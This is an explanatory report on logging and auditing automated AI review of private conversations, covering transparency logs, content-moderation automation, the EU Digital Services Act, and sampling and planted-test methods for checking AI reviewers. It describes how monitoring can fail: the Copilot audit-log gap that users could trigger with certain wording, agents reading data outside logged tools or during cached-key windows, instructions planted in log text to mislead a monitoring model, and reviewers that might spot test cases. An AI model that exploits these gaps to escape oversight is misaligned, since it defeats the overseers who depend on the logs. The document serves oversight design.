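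Suppose the auditor has entry 3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The company sends her an inclusion proof of three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with h4 to get h34. She then combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If her root matches the signed one, the log contains entry 3 exactly as she has it. She can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

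Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. It takes about 20 doublings to get from one entry to a million, so the proof for a million-entry log needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is about 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight entries, the company sends her h5678, and she combines the two hashes and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different h1234, and her result wouldn't match. Most log sizes are less convenient than four and eight, so these proofs can be about twice as long as inclusion proofs. In the article's example, a log that grows from 7 entries to 13 needs a proof of six hashes.

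A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each would pass every check on its own. But the company would have to maintain both versions from then on, and the auditor and the regulator could expose the deception by comparing their signed roots.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, April 2026), an IETF standard for signed receipts, defines a common format for both kinds of proof. This should make it easier to check several companies' logs with the same software.

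### Anthropic's transparency log

Anthropic offers this kind of log in beta, alongside its record of views by employees. Each customer has its own log, and each new event gets a numbered position in it. The hospital from the earlier example can check both kinds of proof on its own computers, without relying on the systems that deliver its feed.

Anthropic's sample event, which records an employee viewing a message, has position 41. If the hospital received events 40 and 42 but not 41, it would know that 41 was missing or late. The proof doesn't cover every field. For example, it leaves out one of the identifiers that show which part of the customer's account the message came from.

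The hospital can use these proofs to confirm that nobody has altered or removed an event since it entered the log, but not that every reading produced an event. If an employee found a way to read messages outside the tools that create events, the tree would have no entry for it and would still pass every check. The tree also has no entries for automated review, which Anthropic leaves out on purpose. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out that logs can record lies too, so an entry can be false from the start.

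### Finding readings that left no entry

The most reliable way to get a complete log is to have the conversation store write an entry before it releases any text, and release nothing if the write fails. The agent then can't leave a reading out. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise recommend that any service an agent uses record the request it received rather than the agent's account of it.

Logging doesn't have to slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The program also wrongly stopped or flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, which could be a bigger nuisance than the delay.

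The store can record only the text that leaves it. It won't notice if someone reads a backup, or if one agent passes messages to another that has no case of its own. To find such readings, the company can compare the log with records kept for other purposes. If the agent's model processed 40 million words in a week and the messages in the log add up to 30 million, something read more than the log shows. (Instructions and repeated readings will explain part of the difference, so the company has to know what is normal.)

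A customer that controls its own encryption key can also compare the review log with its cloud provider's log, which records each use of the key and which the AI company can't edit. But Anthropic warns that it keeps keys in memory for short periods, so a single reading may not produce an entry. If a key stayed in memory for five minutes, an agent could open 300 conversations and leave one entry. Ordinary processing also uses the key. The customer can therefore use the key log to confirm general patterns, but not to count readings. A separate key for each conversation would give a better count, but would require many more requests to the system that manages the keys.

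It also matters who runs the log. Sharif prefers an independent recorder, such as a gateway between the agent and the data, because it has no incentive to leave anything out. That holds if the worry is the agent, but not if it is the company, which may own both the agent and the recorder. Two other drafts differ on who should be trusted with the log. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has the log's operator sign the entries so that the agent can't forge them. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) objects that an agent's operator can change any log it controls, and wants someone independent to hold the evidence. The screenwriter would be better off with Emirdag's version, because she has more reason to distrust the company than its software. Even then, the independent holder can protect only the entries it receives. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their own design fails if a service refuses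 to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

Reconstructing missing log entries afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them at the time. Nian and colleagues tested a method that plants a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. When they removed all the agents' names from a text, the method still attributed 21 to 24 percent of it to the right agent, compared with 4 percent or less for other methods. But the method can only identify an agent from text it wrote, and a reviewer that reads a conversation and dismisses it writes almost nothing.

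### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the customer's audit log showing that it had opened it. He found this by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He then discovered that a user could cause the omission deliberately by wording a request in a certain way. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through the company's files without leaving the usual record.

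Accounts of what the log contained differ slightly. Korman describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the gap was in the contents of the audit events. If an event existed but didn't name the file, an auditor could have seen that someone used Copilot but not what it read. Either way, the logging seems to have depended on the form of Copilot's answer, which logging at the file store would have avoided.

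Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It didn't assign the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier for a security vulnerability, because customers didn't have to install anything. It also told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Pistachio adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, had reported it a year earlier.

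The fix didn't restore the missing entries, so customers needed a notice for more than installing it, and Microsoft's reasoning doesn't account for that. A hospital investigating a leak from June 2025 might clear an employee because the log shows nothing, so it would need to know that the log was unreliable that month.

A second gap appeared within weeks in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Copilot Studio did not log certain administrative actions, including some changes to how agents were shared and how users logged in. Microsoft fixed this by October 5. Logging later became unreliable again for two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported, and it was still unreliable in March 2026.

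One successful test therefore doesn't show that a log will keep working. Planted material can be used to test logs, and not only confidentiality labels. A program could open a few planted conversations every hour, using differently worded requests, and raise an alarm if the matching entries don't appear in the log.

### The log as a privacy risk

An entry such as "self-harm triage agent opened conversation 88140 at 2:13 a.m." reveals sensitive information even though it doesn't quote the conversation. An employee who can't open his former partner's chats could learn from the log how often a classifier had flagged her, and for what. The log therefore needs its own access limits, and reading it should also create an entry. Storing the list that links conversation numbers to users' names in a separate system also helps.

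Hashing does not fully protect short messages. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and points out that nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text. But anyone who suspects what a message said can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. This is easy if the message is "yes" or a phone number, though impractical for long messages. A company can prevent it by mixing a secret value into each hash and destroying that value when it deletes the text.

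Deleting entries is awkward in a log designed to expose missing ones. In Sharif's format, the company replaces a deleted entry with a tombstone, which keeps the entry's number, time and original hash but not its contents, so anyone checking the chain can accept the change. The tombstone still shows that an agent did something at that time, even if the user asked the company to erase everything.

Sharing the log with outsiders creates further risks. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a hash with an outside log reveals that an interaction took place. They also want records from different companies to share a number so that an auditor can connect them. But anyone who obtains several companies' records could use that number to follow a user from one service to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different number for each service when nobody needs to connect the records.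 Steele and colleagues note that receipts can also reveal how many entries a log has. Someone with two receipts could therefore estimate how many reviews took place between them. A company may prefer to keep that number private, but the public has good reason to want it.

### Who reads millions of entries

In the earlier illustration, software flagged 90,000 conversations a week. Five log entries per review would add up to 450,000 a week. At ten seconds per entry, reading them all would take 1,250 hours, the work of about 31 full-time employees. No company is likely to pay for that, and the employees would soon lose concentration. transparency.dev compares an unread log to security cameras that nobody watches, which can help to reconstruct a theft but do nothing to stop it.

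Programs can check every entry against fixed rules. They can confirm that the case existed before the agent opened anything, that someone approved each search of an account's history, and that the agent read nothing after the case closed. People can then review the violations and a random sample of the other entries. A language model could also look for unusual patterns that the rules don't cover. To make this safe, the log should contain only codes and numbers, because a user could plant instructions for the model in free text.

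An auditor should download the whole log rather than rely on the company's search page. According to transparency.dev, an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match. If a user searched for her conversations and found nothing, she would have to trust the company unless someone independent had a full copy of the log to check the result against.

Sometimes only one person can tell that a log entry is false. On the public web, according to transparency.dev, only the owner of a domain can tell that someone has issued a certificate for it without permission. Similarly, if the log shows that an employee asked an agent to read a conversation, she may be the only one who knows that she didn't. The company could send all employees a weekly list of the conversations logged as read at their request. Checking the list would take a minute and might expose a colleague who had used someone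 else's login.

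## Content moderation: what happened when machines took over review

Even a complete log can't show whether an automated reviewer decides as well as the people it replaced. The longest record of evidence comes from social media companies, which have been shifting review work from people to software for well over a decade. Most of what they review is public, but the review process is similar to that for sensitive data.

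### From matching files to applying written rules

Hash matching, an early method still in use, is accurate enough that companies use it to report child-abuse images no employee has opened, but it leaves all new images and text for people to review.

Classifiers can classify new material because a company trains them on its reviewers' past decisions. The company might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers and leave the rest up. The reviewers' decisions on these uncertain cases then help train the next version. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes this arrangement and says that reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software every quarter. Mistakes on this scale can do little harm if people have time to catch them.

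A large language model can apply a policy by reading it. Suppose a network bans weapon sales and then decides to allow antique swords. With a classifier, the company would need reviewers to label many examples of antique swords before it could retrain the classifier. With a language model, it can add a sentence to the instructions. People still have to write the policy, handle appeals and check the model's work. But when human reviewers keep disagreeing about a rule, they show the company that the rule is unclear. The company loses that warning with a model, which may apply an unclear rule the same way every time.

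### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of Covid-19. It had roughly 10,000 reviewers in total (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube let software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be innocent. Removing only the videos that the remaining reviewers had time to confirm would have left more harmful ones online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

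YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, a record at the time. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the previous quarter, while Tubefilter gives 6.1 million. The lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. MyJoyOnline gives the exact numbers of appeals, and Google's *Transparency Report* has figures for a later quarter for comparison.

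| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | A later quarter (2024 or earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Share of removals appealed | 3.0% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | About 7 | About 14 | About 8 |

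Users appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters of 2020, so the number of appeals doubled mainly because the number of removals did. The bigger change was in the success rate of appeals, which rose from a quarter to half.

YouTube took reviewers out of many decisions and, at the same time, began removing videos on weaker evidence. We can't separate the effects of these two changes using the figures, so we can't conclude that the software made twice as many mistakes as people would have. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown.

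When YouTube removed a video without human review, it reduced the harm by issuing a strike only if it was very confident that the video broke the rules. Strikes are penalties that can eventually close a channel. Issuing fewer of them may also have kept the number of appeals down, since a user without a strike has less reason to complain.

By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans." He said people were especially important for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

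### Meta and TikTok replace reviewers

Mohan was talking about the software of 2020, which was much worse at understanding context than current language models. Social media companies now argue that AI reviews at least some kinds of content more accurately than people do.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move more enforcement on Facebook and Instagram to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. These systems use large language models, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. In its post, Meta promised to deploy the systems once they had consistently performed better than its existing methods, but The Star reports that they had already done so.

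Meta seems to have moved quickly from human to AI review. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from June, says that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. The Financial Times' sources expected the switch to save Meta billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says that 90 percent is a goal for certain content formats by the end of the year. Meta says people will still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

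In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the result of AI taking over content review was "a mess." *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the employees, some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users also found it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations.

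Both accounts could be true. Suppose that on a set of test posts, human reviewers made 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Amharic, while the AI made 670 and 200. The AI would have made 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in Amharic. Error figures for each language would show whether this is happening. It would also help to know who decided which answers were mistakes, since the obvious judges are the human reviewers Meta is comparing the AI with.

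TikTok has been making similar cuts for longer. TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) quotes an email telling British staff that redundancies would let the company use technology for "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability." The company had already dismissed all 300 moderators in the Netherlands, according to Briefly's *Hundreds of TikTok UK moderator jobs at risk*. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports that TikTok then planned to replace its 150-person Berlin team with AI and contract workers, and that the team went on strike. By August 2025, TikTok said automation identified and took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. The cuts were continuing in November 2026, when Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported that dismissed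 workers were fighting back.

TikTok's 85 percent is the share of removal work done by software, and it doesn't measure how well the software does that work. A company could raise the share by improving its software or by dismissing the people who removed the rest.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, is a working accountability scheme for decisions about users' content, including those made by machines. Suppose the screenwriter posts one of her violent scenes on a social network, and the network removes it.

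Under Article 17, the network has to send her a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. According to the legal text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law she allegedly broke, an explanation and the ways she can contest it. If the network used automation, it must also give her information about its use in making the decision and tell her whether software detected the post. These are separate facts, because software may flag a post that an employee then removes, or a user may report a post that software removes. If someone reported her scene as illegal, Article 16 entitles that person to an answer too, including whether the network used automation to process or decide on the report.

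Article 20 gives the screenwriter at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. The network can't decide her complaint solely by automated means and must do so "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff." Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for higher-level supervision. A model could then reject her complaint while an employee monitored the overall quality of its decisions. That would be cheaper, but a person would read her scene only if the employee happened to pick her case.

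If she is still unhappy, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body, usually free or for a small fee. The network has to cooperate in good faith but isn't bound by the body's decision.

The public gets information as well. Article 15 requires regular reports on the use of automation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error," and on how many complaints led to a reversal. Under Article 24, platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms must now use a common template for the reports. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists some of the template's requirements, including the share of decisions made with full or partial automation and the number of moderators. The first reports in this format were due in February 2026, according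 to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

Companies that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6 percent of their global revenue. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* describes preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, in a case partly about how easily users can contest decisions.

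### How much moderation is automated

The database should make it easy to count automated decisions. Every published statement shows whether the decision was automated, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests how well different formats work as records of a decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements for the second half of 2025.

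But companies have given contradictory answers. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Trujillo and colleagues found that even with the common template, some platforms still follow different procedures for the reports and the database, and so submit conflicting information.

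One possible reason is that "automated" is hard to define. If software removes a copy of a picture that an employee judged three years ago, one department might call the decision automated and another might attribute it to the employee. The same problem would arise at a chatbot company where a model recommends a ban and an employee approves it in under two minutes. A yes-or-no log field for automation is of little use unless the company defines how to fill it in for such cases.

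The statements also include neither the post nor the user's name, so an outsider can't check whether any single decision was right. *Record Sufficiency* reasonably doesn't count this as a defect, because the law forbids personal data in the database. The reasons that companies give are a better target for criticism. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms took 99 percent of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that most statements cite only a violation of those terms. The DSA requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so each company decides how much detail is enough.

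Delays also make the database harder to use. X submitted almost nothing during the first eight weeks of the period that Trujillo and colleagues studied, and its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, while YouTube generally took one day and LinkedIn had almost no delay.

Even a very large set of moderation records may not show whether platforms changed their enforcement. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions from the months around the 2024 European elections and found no significant change. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing different or the structure of the database had hidden a change.

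### What a reversal rate measures

There is much more data on reversals than on errors. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that in the second half of 2025, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39 percent.

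The 39 percent reversal rate covers only decisions that people chose to appeal, so it doesn't measure how often moderation decisions are wrong. Suppose two networks each remove 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. The first lets users appeal with one tap and receives 2,000 appeals, 600 of them about wrongly removed posts. The second requires a long form and receives only 200 appeals, 160 of them about wrongly removed posts. If both decide every appeal correctly, the first reverses 30 percent of appealed decisions and the second reverses 80 percent, even though both made the same number of mistakes.

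YouTube's figures show the same problem. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 25 percent in early 2020 to 15 percent in the later quarter. This drop doesn't show that removals became more accurate, because users appealed a larger share of them and YouTube reinstated about the same number of videos per 1,000 removals. Neither measure includes wrongly removed videos whose owners never appealed.

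A low reversal rate can also be a bad sign. If a company gave appeals to a copy of the model that made the original decisions, the copy would tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and the reversal rate would fall. Google says that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each YouTube appeal.

Decisions by outside bodies avoid that problem but raise others. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies under Article 21, handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. When the Centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of cases. But in 72 percent of all its decisions, the platform hadn't provided the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Including those defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent, even though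 the Centre couldn't assess whether the platforms had been right in those cases.

Overturn rates also varied widely by type of decision. Of the decisions it reviewed, the Centre overturned 52 percent of removals, 63 percent of decisions to leave content up, and 35 percent of account suspensions. It had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the content, because platforms were usually "unable or unwilling" to supply it. The platforms may have been more willing to share content in cases they expected to win.

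Appeals are still useful evidence if nobody treats them as an error rate. A sudden change in appeals is a warning, as it was at YouTube in 2020. The pattern of successful appeals also helps a company decide where to look first. For example, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70 percent of decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, which is a good reason to check how platforms apply their hate speech rules. A company can also sort its successful appeals by language, rule and model version. If most of them involve song lyrics and began in the week it installed a new model, that model is probably the cause.

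### From public posts to private conversations

Much of this depends on people seeing the decision or the content. Someone whose post is removed usually notices, and other people can report a threatening post that the software missed. That is how Appeals Centre Europe came to review decisions to leave content up. When a model reads the screenwriter's private chat and dismisses the flag, she sees no sign of it. If the model wrongly dismisses a real threat, the intended victim can't report the conversation because they have never seen it.

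A chatbot company that relies on appeals will therefore hear about some wrongful bans but almost never about wrongful dismissals. It has to look for wrongful dismissals itself, for instance by reviewing a sample of dismissed cases.

The DSA wouldn't fill this gap. The rights to complain and to take a dispute to an independent body apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a private chat with a chatbot doesn't do that. Article 17 applies more broadly, to any service that stores content for its users, but whether that includes a chatbot's saved conversations is debatable. If it does, a banned user would receive a statement of reasons that disclosed any use of automation, but users still wouldn't be told about dismissed flags, because dismissing a flag restricts nothing.

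Article 18 requires a service that stores content to promptly inform the authorities when it "becomes aware" of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The article doesn't explain whether a company is aware of content that only its model has processed. If it isn't, a company could avoid the duty by keeping people from reading flagged conversations. But if detection by a model counts as awareness, the company could be responsible for every threat its model detected but didn't pass on, and the review log would be evidence against it.

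Banned users can appeal, but they give up more privacy by appealing if the ban was over a private conversation. Reviewing a public post again usually reveals little that strangers couldn't already see, whereas a user who appeals a ban over private messages about suicide has to accept that an employee, and perhaps an outside body, will read them. Some users would rather lose the account, so the company will see fewer appeals about its most sensitive cases, and it shouldn't take that as a sign that those decisions were right.

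An appeal is also of little use if the company has deleted the conversation or can't find it. The suspended users who went to Appeals Centre Europe had this problem even though their disputes were about social media accounts. Many won by default but never learned whether the suspension was justified.

YouTube's rule on strikes would transfer well to chatbot companies. A company could let a model pause an account for a day but require a person to decide on permanent bans. Human review matters more for these companies than it did for YouTube, because YouTube could restore a wrongly removed video within minutes, but a chatbot company can't undo a police visit that results from a model's mistake.

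## Checking the work of automated reviewers

Appeals almost never reveal wrongful dismissals, so a company needs people or other models to check its automated reviewer's work. Both people and models make more mistakes in this role than one might expect, and they tend to repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. By that standard, the employee in the earlier example, who handles 300 cases a day and approves nearly every ban, is barely overseeing the model.

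The person who checks an automated reviewer's work needs the authority to overrule the model, and must be able to use it without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns about employers who measure how many cases their staff handle. Approving a recommendation takes seconds, while rejecting one may require a written explanation, so a high quota gives the person a reason to agree. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide.

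She also needs enough time, and access to the messages as well as any summary. She should know how often the model is wrong. If one in three of its ban recommendations is a mistake, she should read every case closely, but if only one in 300 is, her time may be better spent on appeals. A named person has to answer for the results and have the power to change the system that produced them.

### The arithmetic of triage

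The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious enough that a person should read them. A detector catches 95 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. An automated reviewer then reads every flagged conversation. It passes 90 percent of the serious cases and 2 percent of the harmless ones to a person, and dismisses the others.

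| | Serious | Harmless | Total | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | About 10,000 | About 10,095 | 0.9% |
| Passed on to people | 85 or 86 | About 200 | About 285 | 30% |
| Dismissed by the automated reviewer | 9 or 10 | About 9,800 | About 9,810 | 0.1% |

Even with an error rate of 0.1 percent, more than 99 percent of the flags are false, because harmless conversations outnumber serious ones by about 100,000 to one. At ten minutes per conversation, reading all the flags would take about 210 people working eight hours a day, while reading the 285 cases that the automated reviewer passes on takes six people. But the automated reviewer also filters out 9 or 10 serious conversations a day, which no person then sees.

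The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it works. It makes the right decision on 97.9 percent of the flagged conversations, but a program that dismissed every flag would be right 99.1 percent of the time. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, therefore reports separately whether a model mostly flags harmless content or mostly misses harmful content. It also finds that, on average, the tested models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. A company whose reviewer escalates only the cases it is unsure about will therefore miss some mistakes the reviewer is confident about.

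Systems with similar accuracy can also require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

An audit of the 285 cases that reach people measures how many of the reviewer's alarms are false, but it can't find wrongly dismissed cases. Many companies would start with this audit because employees read those cases anyway, but it can make a worse reviewer look better. Suppose a new version passes on 60 percent of the serious cases and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Employees would then receive about 107 cases a day, more than half of them serious, so the new version would seem to them like a clear improvement. But it would dismiss 38 serious cases a day, four times as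 many as before.

### Sampling the dismissals

To find wrongly dismissed cases, someone has to read conversations that the reviewer dismissed. About one in 1,030 of these conversations is serious, so a random sample of about 3,100 has a 5 percent chance of containing no serious case. The company could reach that number by reading 100 dismissals a day for a month and pooling the results.

A sample of 3,100 dismissals is enough to find a mistake but not to measure how common mistakes are. It would contain three serious cases on average if the reviewer missed 10 percent of serious cases, and six if it missed 20 percent. Even at the lower rate, about one sample in twelve would contain six or more by chance, so the company couldn't confidently distinguish the two rates. A sample of 31,000 would contain about 30 serious cases on average at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one, a clear difference.

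Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In large lawsuits, software helps decide which documents people read, and lawyers sample the rest to estimate how many are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of how much relevant material a search found. They may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. A two-point margin would be far too wide for the chatbot company, because only 0.1 percent of its dismissals are serious. A sample of 2,399 dismissals would contain no serious ones about one time in ten.

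The people who read the sample will make mistakes too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's method for estimating how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1 percent of items are violations, a labeler who wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless items as violations will produce about as many false finds as real ones. The same would happen with the dismissals, so a second person should check every apparent find before the company concludes that its automated reviewer failed.

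Pinterest needs fewer labels because it is more likely to sample content that a separate model rates as risky. It corrects for this in the estimate, so an item it was ten times as likely to pick counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this sampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. With a tenfold increase, the chatbot company would need to read only about 310 dismissals to have a 95 percent chance of finding a serious one. Every dismissal must still have some chance of being picked, because the risk model may underrate the same threats that the reviewer does.

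Sampling is little help in finding the five serious conversations that the detector never flagged. They are among almost 10 million others, so the company would have to read about 6 million random conversations to have the same chance of finding one. It has to rely instead on conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, reports from other users and investigations after something has gone wrong.

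### The privacy cost of an audit

For each dismissal in the sample, an employee reads a private conversation that no person had reviewed before. In a sample of 3,100, about 3,097 are harmless. The screenwriter's pages could easily be among them, although the automated reviewer had cleared her and no employee suspected her. Employees already read about 285 conversations a day, so auditing 100 more a day increases human reading by about a third.

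Skipping the audit for this reason would be hard to defend, because the company would have no idea how many threats it was missing.

### Planted test cases

A company can measure some of the reviewer's mistakes without reading anyone's messages. It can write realistic threats, put them in the queue and count how many the reviewer dismisses. If the reviewer dismisses 30 of 300 planted threats, its true miss rate on such cases is probably between 7 and 14 percent. Employees would have to read about 31,000 private conversations to find 30 real misses by random sampling.

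Pinterest similarly requires an AI labeler to do well enough on expert-labeled examples before the company uses it for a new policy. Pinterest repeats the test on updated examples to detect changes in the model, the policy or the content. A chatbot company should likewise rerun its planted cases whenever it changes the reviewer's model or instructions.

Planted cases cover only the threats their writers can imagine. A reviewer might catch all 300 and still miss real threats in slang that none of the writers knew. It might also recognize the tests if they are tidier than real conversations. Random sampling is the only one of these methods that can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody thought of, so the company needs both random samples and planted cases. It also has to make sure that no employee calls the police about an invented threat.

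### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If an auditor receives only cases the model dismissed, she knows its decision before she starts reading. The company should therefore mix dismissed and escalated cases and remove the labels.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used this method on posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers judged each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.813, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers judged 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts unsafe, which suggests that harmful posts can get past Bluesky's human and automated moderation.

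Double review also allows a fair comparison between people and models. Dobi and colleagues scored both against answers that policy experts had settled. The table shows, in percentage points, how each compared with a single trained non-expert reviewer.

| Reviewer | Violations caught, policy A | Harmless items wrongly flagged, policy A | Violations caught, policy B | Harmless items wrongly flagged, policy B |
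|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI judgments | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Three people together did better than one on every measure. Gemini caught more violations than the single human reviewer but also raised more false alarms, while GPT-5.4 caught fewer and raised fewer. A company might prefer Gemini's pattern if it wants to miss few threats, or GPT-5.4's if it worries about wrongful bans. These models are no longer their makers' latest, and Pinterest's content is mostly images posted for others to see, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer models reviewing private conversations.

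### A second AI reviewer

A second model can cheaply reread all 9,810 dismissals without exposing any conversation to another person, but models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model also missed 10 percent of serious cases, and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would catch all but about one of the 9 or 10 that the first model missed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how correlated AI judges' errors are when they choose the better of two responses. It converts that correlation into the number of independent judges a group is equivalent to, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built on smaller open models, *r* was about 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI,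 Anthropic and xAI, *r* was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4. Each of these three was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

In the triage example, a correlation of 0.56 means that both reviewers would miss about 6 percent of the serious cases. The second reviewer would catch about four of the nine or ten that the first one missed. It would also flag up to about 200 harmless conversations a day, which people would have to read. Catching four more threats may well be worth the extra reading, but the company shouldn't treat agreement between the two models as strong evidence that a dismissal was right.

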